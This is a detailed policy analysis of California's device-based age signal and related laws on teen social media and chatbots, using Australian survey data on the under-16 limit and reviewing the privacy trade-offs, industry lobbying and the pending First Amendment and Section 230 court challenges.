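Iain Corby, executive director of the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade group for companies that sell age checks, objected in April 2025 that the bill required no real age assurance. He wrote that some parents don't use parental controls and that children get around them, according to Privacy Daily's *Age Verification Providers Criticize Calif. Bill on Age Assurance Signals* (2025). His members would profit from a law that required independent checks, but he could still be right about families.

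Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the country's social media age limit began and again in March and April 2026 (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). In the second survey, 357 children who still had an account on a restricted platform chose one or more reasons why they still had it.

| Why the child still had an account | Share of the 357 |
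|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped the child get around the limit | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

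False ages were common, but only about 39 of the 357 children said a parent had helped them. This is mildly encouraging for California, where a parent is supposed to enter the age. About two thirds of the Australian parents also said they supported the limit at least somewhat.

But eSafety thought that children and parents rarely used workarounds because they rarely needed them. If a platform never asks a 14-year-old for her age, she doesn't need her mother's help to get around the limit. Parents might help more often once platforms start enforcing age limits.

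California also gives some parents a reason to lie that parents elsewhere don't have. AB 1709 makes no exception for parental consent, so a mother who trusts her 14-year-old with a recommended feed can allow it only by entering an older age on the phone. The stricter rule might therefore make the age signal less accurate, at least in families that disagree with it.

On the other hand, entering a child's age once at setup can protect her even if her parents don't follow what she does online. In the Australian survey, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A parent can't report an account on an app she has never heard of, but the app still receives the right age bracket if she entered the correct birth date on the phone.

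The signal could also correct false ages that children gave years ago. eSafety's figure of 37.1% presumably includes some of these children. If a girl claimed to be 14 when she was 12, the platform will have her age as 16 when she is really 14. If her phone then reports "13 to 15", the California act requires the platform to use that range, unless it treats the age on her old account as clear and convincing information. It would be a mistake to treat an age she typed herself that way.

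Of the tricks in the table, make-up and borrowed documents don't help against a typed birth date, because nobody checks a face or a document. A VPN doesn't change the age in the signal either, but it could make a child in San Diego appear to be in Nevada, where a platform might not apply California's rules.

Sharing is harder to measure. One in five of the Australian children had used a restricted platform without an account of their own both before and after the limit began. eSafety says this is probably because some platforms work without logging in and some children use an account that belongs to a parent, sibling or friend. The survey doesn't separate these two explanations, and children may use a borrowed account on their own device, so we can't tell from it how many would send an adult's signal in California.

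### What Australia's limit achieved

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. A court can impose penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars on platforms that don't. Children and parents face no penalty.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to eSafety's March 2026 progress report, *Social Media Minimum Age*. By the start of March, they had blocked more than 300,000 others, including new accounts that children had created or tried to create.

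The Assembly privacy committee told California lawmakers that 2.5 million children had held the 4.7 million accounts. But eSafety warned that its figure is a count of accounts, not of children who lost access, because one child may have had accounts on several platforms and some accounts were inactive.

The surveys, which are a better guide to what children do, found a smaller change.

| Measure | Before the limit | After the limit |
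|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to 898 parents | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account, according to 803 children | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children aged 10 to 15 who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) describes the parents' survey, which took five minutes and ran online from 19 January to 2 February. The parents reported a fall of about 18 percentage points, while the children reported about 10. The surveys covered different ages and ran at different times, and some children may have regained accounts in between. But many parents didn't know what their children were using, so I expect the children's answers are more accurate.

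About 13% of the children had an account before the limit and none afterwards, but most of them kept using at least one restricted platform without an account. Only 3% of all the children lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms altogether. About three in five still used social media every day, the same share as before.

The share of children with their own YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, but the share who used YouTube fell only from 78.0% to 73.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. Anyone can watch YouTube without signing in, and a child in California who did so on the website would send no age signal.

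Some children seem to have moved to other services. Use of Pinterest, which wasn't on the regulator's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children reported using messaging services and online games more often. eSafety couldn't tell whether the limit caused this or children's habits were changing anyway. The survey had no comparison group of children without a limit, so the same doubt applies to the fall in accounts.

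The regulator mainly blamed the platforms. Its March report described several practices that made the limit easy to avoid:

- At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had given the wrong age.
- Some let a child repeat the same check ten times or more, although the firms that supply the technology recommend no more than five attempts.
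- Some blocked a child who entered a young age for only a few hours, after which she could try again with an older one.
- Some made parents prove their relationship before reporting a child's account, for example with a lawyer's letter.

The regulator's investigations were still under way in late July, according to MLex's *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (2026). Because platforms enforced Australia's age limit poorly, its results don't yet show what a well-enforced limit would do.

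California's signal addresses the most common failure, not asking for a user's age, because developers must request every new user's age bracket. The DAAA's ban on prompting users to change their age would also prohibit invitations like the one above. A parent who can edit the phone's age setting doesn't need a lawyer's letter to change a child's age.

It does much less about false ages. Australia's eSafety regulator tells platforms that they can't rely only on a user's declared age. It suggests Apple's age range interface as one extra source, alongside face estimates, bank checks and software that looks for signs of a younger user. California instead makes the age on a device the main evidence.

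### How many of 1,000 devices would be wrong

Nobody yet knows how many children in California will use a device set to an adult's age. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show what that number would mean in practice.

Suppose children under 16 are the usual users of 1,000 phones and tablets, each with ten apps. Suppose also that every device sends a signal and that all the errors come from devices registered to adults.

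| Assumed share of devices registered to adults | Devices that report "18 or over" | Devices that report the child's bracket | Apps that receive the wrong bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 300 | 700 | 3,000 |

If the signal misidentified 10% of children as adults, it would be far better than a website that lets anyone click "I am over 18". At 30%, it would still identify most children correctly, but a platform that relied on it alone would treat almost a third of them as adults.

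The last column shows a weakness of asking for a child's age only once. If the phone has the wrong age, every app that relies on it will too, whereas if a child lies to a single app, the others may still have her real age.

The real number of errors could be higher, because some children will have a false age below 18 and some devices will send no signal. It could also be lower, because a platform may hold a parent's statement that overrides the signal. The Australian figure of 10.9% measures how many children with surviving accounts had a parent's help, not how many devices carry an adult's age, so it isn't evidence for the 10% assumption.

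### Face estimates near 16 and 18

People without documents can instead have their age estimated from their face. An Australian government trial found that this works well for people much older or younger than the age limit. But errors increase near the limit, according to eSafety, so platforms that offered a face check to 14- and 15-year-olds should have expected many of them to pass as 16.

The Assembly privacy committee made the same criticism of age estimates based on faces, behaviour or device data, writing that they "perform unreliably at precisely the age boundaries that matter most".

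New York's error limits suggest how much errors may increase close to an age limit. For a limit of 18, they rise from 2% at ages 14 and 15 to 15% at 17. These are legal maximums, not measured error rates, and a good product might do better. A face check for California's limit of 16 could have similar trouble with 15-year-olds, who are also one year below the limit, although faces may change at a different rate at those ages.

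The 18.2% in the Australian survey is not a measured error rate, because it leaves out children who lost all their accounts after a check caught them and includes children who never took a check. Calculating an error rate would require the number of under-16s who took the check and the number who passed.

The two methods also make different kinds of mistake. A face check will often confuse a 15-year-old with a 16-year-old but should seldom take a nine-year-old for an adult. A device check will take a nine-year-old for an adult every time the child uses a tablet registered to their father. When the registered age is correct, though, the device check separates a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old better than any face check could.

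Using both the age signal and face checks would catch more errors. A platform could follow the signal in ordinary cases and ask for a face check when an "18 or over" account looked like a young child's. This would be less private than using the signal alone.

### Whether a typed age is more private

The privacy argument for the signal is that it requires less personal data than checking documents or estimating ages. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that checking documents could mean sending them to dozens of platforms, and would shut out people who have none, including many teenagers. Estimating ages avoids the documents but requires a lot of other data. California's system requires neither the documents nor that other data, and an app receives only one of four broad age brackets.

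EFF compares the age signal with having no age check. In its May letter opposing AB 1856, the group objected that the act puts an age gate in front of every app, including dictionaries, maps and school resources that contain nothing harmful. It also said device makers would have to store more sensitive data, which "could easily be misused or inadvertently exposed".

Other opponents agreed with parts of this. Apple warned that broad age rules for devices could expose "sensitive, personally identifiable information" even for basic apps, according to AppleInsider's *Google, Facebook like California's new age check law, but Apple hates it*. The MPA, which represents film studios, objected that even developers that bar minors must request the age brackets of minors who try to download their apps. The Assembly privacy committee quoted the MPA as calling this a "needless exchange of minors' data".

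The age bracket doesn't identify anyone by itself, and the act limits what companies may request and share. But developers usually have other information about the user. A developer that has a girl's name, photograph and location from her account will now also know that she is under 13. The system gives the same information to every developer, including the few that may have bad intentions, and the act's limits on sharing won't protect her from them.

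I think whether the age signal is "more private" depends on what would happen without it. It is clearly more private for someone who would otherwise have to upload a licence to a social media company, but less private for someone who only wants a torch app that would never have asked her age. The European credential avoids much of this problem because people show it only to services that ask for it, though they must first prove their age to an issuer.

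The danger of collecting documents is real. EFF's letter links to coverage of two hacks, one at an age verification company, which EFF wrote about in June 2024, and one at the chat service Discord. The letter gives no figures for either, so it is evidence that such breaches happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

A leak from California's system would probably do less damage to each person than a leak of driver's licences. A licence shows a name, address, photograph and licence number, which a criminal could use for fraud, while an age bracket shows only that someone is, say, 13 to 15. A birth date is more sensitive, and Apple, Google or Microsoft would hold it next to other account data, but many users have already given those companies a birth date. The greater risk is that thousands of small developers will hold brackets, and some will have poor security.

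The signal's privacy also depends on whether companies accept it without further proof. If a platform asks for a document anyway, because a regulator expects better evidence or another state's law requires it, the user has disclosed her age twice. EFF argued that no method is both entirely accurate and protective of privacy. California's signal is private largely because nobody checks it, so each step to make it more accurate is likely to reduce that privacy.

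### Who should have to ask

The companies disagree partly about what works and partly about who should pay. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Age Check Legislation* (2025) described lobbyists for both sides moving from state to state to weaken or redirect bills and reduce their clients' risks.

Meta wants users' ages checked before they reach its apps. It supported the California act because the act would "centralize age verification within app stores and operating systems", according to a statement in *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025). Meta, Snap and X had told South Dakota legislators that the app store was the "most sensible and effective place for age verification", Pluribus News reported in *Social media titans back S.D. app store age verification bill*.

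This has practical advantages, since a family answers once instead of once per app, and small developers don't have to build their own checks. But Meta also has much to gain. If the duty fell on app makers, they would face costly lawsuits and need new systems to handle children's data, according to Fortune. Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025) reported, citing three people familiar with the funding, that Meta has helped to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that campaigns for app store checks.

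Apple would rather have the services themselves check ages, Biometric Update reported. That position is consistent with its privacy warning and also serves its own interest, since it runs both an operating system and an app store and would have to comply as both. Apple helped defeat an app store bill in Louisiana before the state later passed one, according to Pluribus News.

Google changed sides on the California bill. It opposed the bill in July 2025, when the text still required parents to approve downloads, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check* (2025). By September, after senators had removed that requirement, Google called the bill "one of the most thoughtful approaches" it had seen and described child safety as a responsibility that companies share. Sharing that responsibility suits Google better than most companies, because it owns Android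 and the Play store as well as YouTube. The amended bill also did not require Google to verify ages or collect parents' consent.

The film studios wanted their streaming services "to rely on their own customer data", as the MPA put it. A service with a child's profile may well have more information about who is watching than the television or tablet does. Using that data would also have saved the studios money and let them keep control of their own systems.

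Child safety groups cared less about which company did the asking. Children Now, which sponsored the act, gathered support from hundreds of organisations in *380+ Pro-Kid Organizations Unite to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Common Sense Media liked that the act spread responsibility across the industry but didn't treat the signal as a finished solution. Its *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying that the act "begins to lay the groundwork" for a safer online world. These groups have no legal duty to pass to someone else, but they want the further laws that the signal makes possible.

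EFF opposes giving any company this duty, mainly on free speech grounds. It also objected to the burden on volunteer software projects, but lawmakers largely addressed that by exempting open-source software. EFF sells neither phones nor social media, but opposing online age limits is a large part of its work.

The age-check vendors take almost the opposite view to Meta. Corby told Privacy Daily that controls should sit "as close to the harm as possible". That would mean a check at each risky service, which would also bring his members more customers.

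Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that some social media platforms had chosen not to use the age interfaces available to them, or were still deciding, even though they had "advocated for years for app stores to take a stronger role". It didn't name the platforms. Their reluctance suggests that making an age signal available isn't enough, and that California was right to require developers to request it.

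However, the evidence doesn't show that platforms should be free of the duty. Operating systems are well placed to ask for an age, but platforms are better placed to notice that it is wrong. A phone stores what someone typed at setup, while a platform can see that a user who declared herself an adult spends her evenings chatting with a class of 12-year-olds, and it can receive a report from her mother.

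### Lobbying over liability

By autumn 2026, both the app store companies and Meta had also sought to limit their legal liability. On 5 October, McConvey (2026), in *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills*, reported on the app store companies' efforts and described a widening split between two parts of Silicon Valley. According to Mion (2026), in *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children*, Meta lobbied Congress in June to include immunity from such lawsuits in the proposed Kids Online Safety Act, while it faced thousands of complaints.

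If both campaigns succeeded, a child whose age the system got wrong might have nobody to sue. The companies would probably answer that they shouldn't pay for a parent's false entry. That is reasonable when they had no way of knowing the entry was false, but less so when a company's own records show a different age.

Meta supports Alabama's app store law but belongs to a trade group that is suing to stop it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members also include Apple and Google, announced the lawsuit on 28 October and says the law probably violates the First Amendment (CCIA, 2026). Everett (2026), in *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*, reported that the state's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, was meanwhile asking parents to help write the rules. In 2025 Meta acknowledged that it and the association don't always agree, according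 to Insurance Journal.

California's compromise gave each large company part of what it wanted. Meta got an age from the device, and Apple and Google avoided the age verification and private lawsuits in Utah's original law. Tech Policy Press' *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle* said the California approach "would largely preserve the status quo", in which users declare their own ages. This is right about how ages are entered. The operating system must ask for an age and the app must act on it, but neither has to check whether it is true. The article understates the change, though, because the operating system must also pass the age to the app, which is then legally treated as knowing it.

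## Free speech and the court challenges

On 4 November 2026, Meta, Google and TikTok each filed a federal suit against the limits on feeds and autoplay in AB 1709, the law that sets out what platforms must do with a user's age. Meta had supported the separate law that requires phones to report that age. The companies rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, and on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

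Federal judges have ruled on two older California laws with much of the same wording, SB 976 and the 2022 design code. California has won the most important of those disputes so far, often because the companies hadn't produced enough evidence. In those cases, the companies can try again.

### How courts test a law that affects speech

A court first asks whether the law affects expression, because the First Amendment claim fails if it doesn't. If the law does affect expression, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it depends on the topic or message of the speech.

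A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson applied both tests to SB 976 for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. SB 976 barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received without a parent's consent. This rule was content-based because a platform could show the post but not that fact about it. It failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or taught families to use them. Another rule made minors' accounts private by default.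 Because it applied regardless of what the posts said, the court used intermediate scrutiny, and the rule passed.

Companies can challenge a law in two ways. In an as-applied challenge, a company uses evidence about its own service to ask the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. In a facial challenge, the company asks the court to block the law for everyone. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

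NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, couldn't show this for SB 976's feed rules. It gave the court detailed evidence about only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, although the law might also cover sports sites, chess sites and Airbnb. Nelson conceded that the Supreme Court may demand an unrealistic showing. NetChoice also couldn't bring an as-applied challenge to the feed rules for its members, because a judge would need to examine how each member's feed works, so the companies have since sued in their own names.

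Most of the rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while a case continues. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. If a judge refuses an injunction, the company can still win the case.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides state laws that conflict with it. A platform that relies on Section 230 emphasises that the posts come from its users, while under the First Amendment it emphasises that it selects them. These arguments are in tension, but a company can make both because selecting posts is different from writing them.

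### Whether a recommended feed is the platform's own speech

Meta (2025) argued in its complaint over SB 976 that its feeds are edited compilations of other people's expression. The Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects such compilations. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that YouTube claimed a right to express its view of which videos are relevant, valuable and appropriate for each user.

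California responds that SB 976 regulates how a feed works, not the content of its posts. The law limits the use of a minor's personal data to choose which posts the minor sees. It doesn't require a platform to carry any post or stop it from removing posts that break its rules.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression, but it left open whether algorithms that respond only to what users do online are expression too. Nelson described a range, from algorithms that carry out human editorial directions, which are more likely to count as expression, to those that simply give users what they appear to want, which probably don't.

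On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976's feed rules because Meta, TikTok and YouTube had not shown that their personalised feeds were expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

Meta's system, for example, predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines such predictions into one score. The companies said that the resulting feed conveys a message to the user, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the user's own data determines what the feed shows. If a teenager sees a series of cat videos, that reflects her habits, not a decision by anyone at the company that cats are good.

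Davila contrasted this with content moderation. When Meta bans hate speech, people at the company have judged the content of the posts, and the ban applies whatever a particular user likes. The companies argued that moderation and personalisation are too connected to separate, and that people design and supervise the ranking systems. Davila found that the systems first remove posts that break the rules and then rank the rest, and he didn't accept that choosing engagement as a goal amounts to a message.

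His reasoning works best for a feed that ranks posts purely by predicted engagement. A platform that deliberately gave science videos extra weight for teenagers would be closer to the editorial end of Nelson's range. Google may be trying to make that kind of case against AB 1709. Its complaint mentions YouTube's efforts to give under-16s "safe, responsible, and enriching experiences" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

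The companies appealed and asked Davila to block the feed rules in the meantime. Attorney General Rob Bonta replied that California should be free to enforce a law that protects children's health, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026). MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that Davila refused again later in August because the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause irreparable harm.

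Even if the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are expressive, the companies won't automatically win. Davila never reached the question of scrutiny, so a court would still have to apply either strict or intermediate scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny seems more likely, since Nelson already rejected the argument that SB 976 as a whole is content-based.

### What young people have a right to see

The companies also rely on their young users' rights. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) quoted the Supreme Court's statement that minors have "a significant measure of First Amendment protection". In the 2025 suits, Google added that minors should be able to discover videos without a parent's permission.

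The state replies that SB 976 doesn't remove any posts, and that a 15-year-old can still search for a subject or follow the people who post about it. Davila accepted this. The companies argued that searching YouTube's roughly 20 billion videos won't always find what a user wants. They cited a case in which cable operators had stopped showing certain channels for two thirds of the day, but Davila saw a clear difference between programmes that nobody could watch and videos that a user can look up.

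A search box is less useful to a teenager who doesn't know what to look for. A girl who has just started playing the cello can search for lessons, but she is unlikely to search for a composer she has never heard of. It is harder to say whether the Constitution protects that kind of discovery than whether it protects access to a video she already knows about.

The state's reply is harder to defend for AB 1709, which lets a platform delete the accounts of under-16s instead of offering them a version without the feed. If the service requires an account, they then can't search for anything on it. The state could say that the platform chose to exclude them, but the company would answer that AB 1709 gave it only two choices. Nelson also noted that families who disagree with California about the risks can opt out of SB 976, but they can't opt out of AB 1709.

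### Whether an age check burdens adults

To restrict feeds for minors, a platform has to determine which users are adults. NetChoice argued that this deters adults from seeing lawful speech because they must first prove their age.

The most important free speech ruling on age verification is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. Texas requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A trade group for the adult industry sued and lost 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep such material from children and that checking age is an ordinary way to do so. The majority considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law singles out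 speech by its content and adults have a right to see that speech.

*Paxton* helps California because adults only have to type an age or birth date under the DAAA. If a state can require identification, typing a date seems unlikely to be too great a burden.

But the Texas law covers only sites where children have no right to see a large share of the material. The DAAA applies to almost every kind of app, including the dictionaries and maps that EFF mentioned in its objections, and AB 1709 restricts feeds full of posts that are lawful for children. A court could therefore decide that *Paxton* doesn't apply. California would then emphasise that the DAAA doesn't itself stop anyone from reading anything.

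The argument that the burden is light is weaker for the SB 976 check, which could require adults whose phones send no signal to provide a selfie or a licence.

In 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on SB 976's age checks because the Attorney General hadn't yet said what they would involve. Judge Nelson noted that some methods run in the background and require nothing from the user. EPIC had similarly argued that the constitutionality of an age check depends on its details. The court also held that NetChoice couldn't base an as-applied claim for its members on the interests of internet users in general. Users who think the checks burden their speech would have to sue for themselves, and they will have actual checks to challenge from January 2027.

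### What the Texas app store case adds

The Texas App Store Accountability Act is more comparable to the DAAA than the pornography law is, because it covers all kinds of apps. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a child can enter or buy a book.

The later orders that let Texas enforce the act during the appeal don't settle whether it is constitutional, and courts in California don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit.

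Pitman's comparison depends on age checks and parental approval of downloads, and California's law requires neither. If the Texas act survives, a legal challenge to the DAAA will look weak. The DAAA could still stand after a final ruling against the Texas act, particularly if that ruling is based on parental consent.

### The ruling on the first design code

In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on the 2022 design code, which AB 2246 replaces. The code required businesses to estimate the ages of child users or give everyone the protections meant for children, and AB 2246 keeps that choice. A district judge had blocked the requirement, reasoning that it would lead businesses to collect private information that users might not want to share.

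In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court that NetChoice had again failed to meet the standard for a facial challenge. The court lifted that part of the injunction. It didn't hold that every form of age estimation is lawful, and a company could still bring an as-applied challenge with evidence about its own users.

NetChoice had also argued that the whole code was content-based because it applied to services that children are likely to use. Smith disagreed, reasoning that the code can cover a business simply because many of its users are children, so it might apply to a payment or ride-hailing app that publishes nothing aimed at them. Applying the parts of the definition that mention cartoons and celebrities may require looking at content, but NetChoice hadn't shown that those cases outweigh the rest.

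The court kept other parts of the code blocked. It found the rules on using children's data and the ban on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) too vague for a business to know what they forbade. In 2024 it also upheld a block on the requirement to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. AB 2246's statement that a business needn't keep children from seeing particular media seems intended to avoid the same problem.

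### EPIC's warning about a ban

In a letter of 18 June, EPIC (2026) told the Senate privacy committee that courts would swiftly strike down AB 1709's ban on accounts for under-16s. Lawmakers had reason to listen because EPIC had defended both SB 976 and the design code in court.

EPIC accepted that protecting children from addictive design was an important aim and that the bill was content-neutral, but argued that the ban would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Under the draft, a platform that kept its recommended feed for adults would have had to shut out all children, even if it turned the feed off for them. That would stop a 15-year-old from messaging friends or reading the news there, but it would not protect her from anything. Banning the features would achieve the same aim and restrict much less speech.

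EPIC's letter said that every trial court that had ruled on the merits of such bans had blocked them, and it cited nine decisions. It acknowledged that appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit had let two of these laws take effect while the cases continued. EPIC also worried that a defeat would give companies language from the ruling to use against SB 976, which was doing well in court.

Lawmakers answered the main objection. The enacted law bans the features and allows accounts without them, which is close to the alternative that EPIC proposed. Two of its concerns remain:

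- **The option to delete accounts.** EPIC pointed out that platforms in Florida had responded to that state's law by removing children and not by changing their design. A platform in California can do the same.
- **The language of a ban.** EPIC warned that judges might react badly to a design rule presented as a ban. The defence of a minimum age that remains in AB 1709's findings gives the companies something to quote.

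### The suits over AB 1709

The three complaints name Bonta as the defendant. The Dispute Index lists the courts, case numbers and main themes.

| Company | Federal court in California | Case number | What the complaint emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Northern District | 5:26-cv-13204 | Parents' right to choose |
| Meta | Northern District | 3:26-cv-13201 | Editorial discretion |
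| TikTok | Central District | 2:26-cv-12965 | The need to redesign its service for younger users |

Each company asks the court to declare the provisions it challenges unlawful and to stop the state from enforcing them against the company's services. These are as-applied claims, so the companies do not have to meet the burden that defeated NetChoice. Lecher reported that they want the courts to act before 1 January. Lecher and The Dispute Index, both writing on 6 November, reported no ruling. All three suits concern AB 1709, not the DAAA or SB 1119.

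Meta argues in its complaint that AB 1709 would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Davila's August order is a serious obstacle to that argument, because AB 1709 uses SB 976's definition of an addictive feed. TikTok filed in a different district, where a judge may consider Davila's order but doesn't have to follow it. A Ninth Circuit decision in the SB 976 appeal would bind both districts.

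Google's parental-choice argument fits the new law better than the old one. If a court applies First Amendment scrutiny, Google can point out that California already has a less restrictive rule for the same feeds, since SB 976 allows them with parental consent. The state could answer that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive rule, and that younger teenagers need more protection than parental consent provides.

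According to The Dispute Index, Google argues that Section 230, a federal law, overrides the restrictions on both autoplay and feeds. Its First Amendment claim concerns the feed, so it relies on Section 230 for autoplay. The companies' strongest Section 230 argument is that choosing and presenting other people's videos is what a publisher does, so a state can't penalise them for it. California can reply that autoplay is the platform's own design, and that the penalty would be the same whatever the video showed.

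There is little recent guidance on which side is right. In the design code case, the district judge thought NetChoice's Section 230 claim was unlikely to succeed, partly because the two sides had written so little about it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit did not decide the question in a separate case about harmful design, which state attorneys general, users and school districts had brought against Meta. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court ruled it had no jurisdiction yet and that Meta cannot appeal until the trial court case ends.

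Courts could pause enforcement around the new year even if the companies lose at first. In 2024, Judge Davila left SB 976's feed rules in place, but the Ninth Circuit then stopped California from enforcing any part of the law until it decided NetChoice's appeal in September 2025.

### If a court blocks one of the laws

The 2026 laws refer to one another, so a ruling against one could change how another works.

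| What a court blocks | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 | The ban on feeds and autoplay for under-16s | The device signal; SB 976's rule on parental consent; the chatbot law and design code |
| The DAAA | The duties to ask for an age and to send and request the signal; the rule that a signal creates actual knowledge | The other laws, with different ways to comply |
| SB 976's age checks | The substitute check for users without a signal | The device signal, and the laws that use it |

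If a court blocks AB 1709 for Meta alone, a 14-year-old's phone will still send Instagram her age range, 13 to 15. Instagram will still legally know that she is a minor, so SB 976 will require a parent's consent before Instagram shows her a recommended feed. The main change is that her mother can allow the feed, which AB 1709 would otherwise prohibit even with her consent. The order wouldn't cover companies that didn't sue, so they would still have to withhold the feed.

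Losing the DAAA would cause more disruption. Under AB 1709, platforms would have to use the SB 976 check for everyone, which could involve estimating age from a face or asking for a document. Chatbot companies could do the same or give every user the child protections. AB 2246 has no such fallback, so a business would have to protect everyone or argue that it could estimate ages another way. A successful suit by people who object to typing a birth date could therefore leave many Californians facing a more intrusive check, unless the court blocked that check too.

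Apple, Google and Microsoft could keep offering their age interfaces voluntarily. But users and parents could then refuse to share an age, and developers wouldn't have to ask for one. An app that received an age might still have to act on it, because SB 976 has its own test of actual knowledge.

Meta and Google both supported the DAAA, so they have little reason to challenge it. A developer who doesn't want to ask for users' ages, or an adult who doesn't want to give her age, is a more natural challenger.

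SB 1119 raises a different problem because it limits what a chatbot may express, including romantic interest and excessive praise. If a court decided a chatbot's replies are protected speech, those limits would look content-based and might face strict scrutiny. Nelson called artificial intelligence a "doctrinal and factual question mark" in this area of law. A ruling against those limits wouldn't affect the device signal, and it might also leave the law's time limits and notification settings in place.

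AB 1709 borrows only SB 976's method of determining age, so a ruling against SB 976's feed rules in the pending appeal wouldn't necessarily remove the substitute age check. But a finding that addictive feeds are protected speech would help the companies challenge both laws.

A court can also remove part of a law and keep the rest. Nelson explained that in California, the invalid part must be separable in wording and function, and the legislature must have been willing to pass the rest without it. He removed SB 976's rule on like counts this way. A judge who objected only to AB 1709's requirement to delete children's accounts could perhaps strike it and leave the ban on feeds and autoplay in force.
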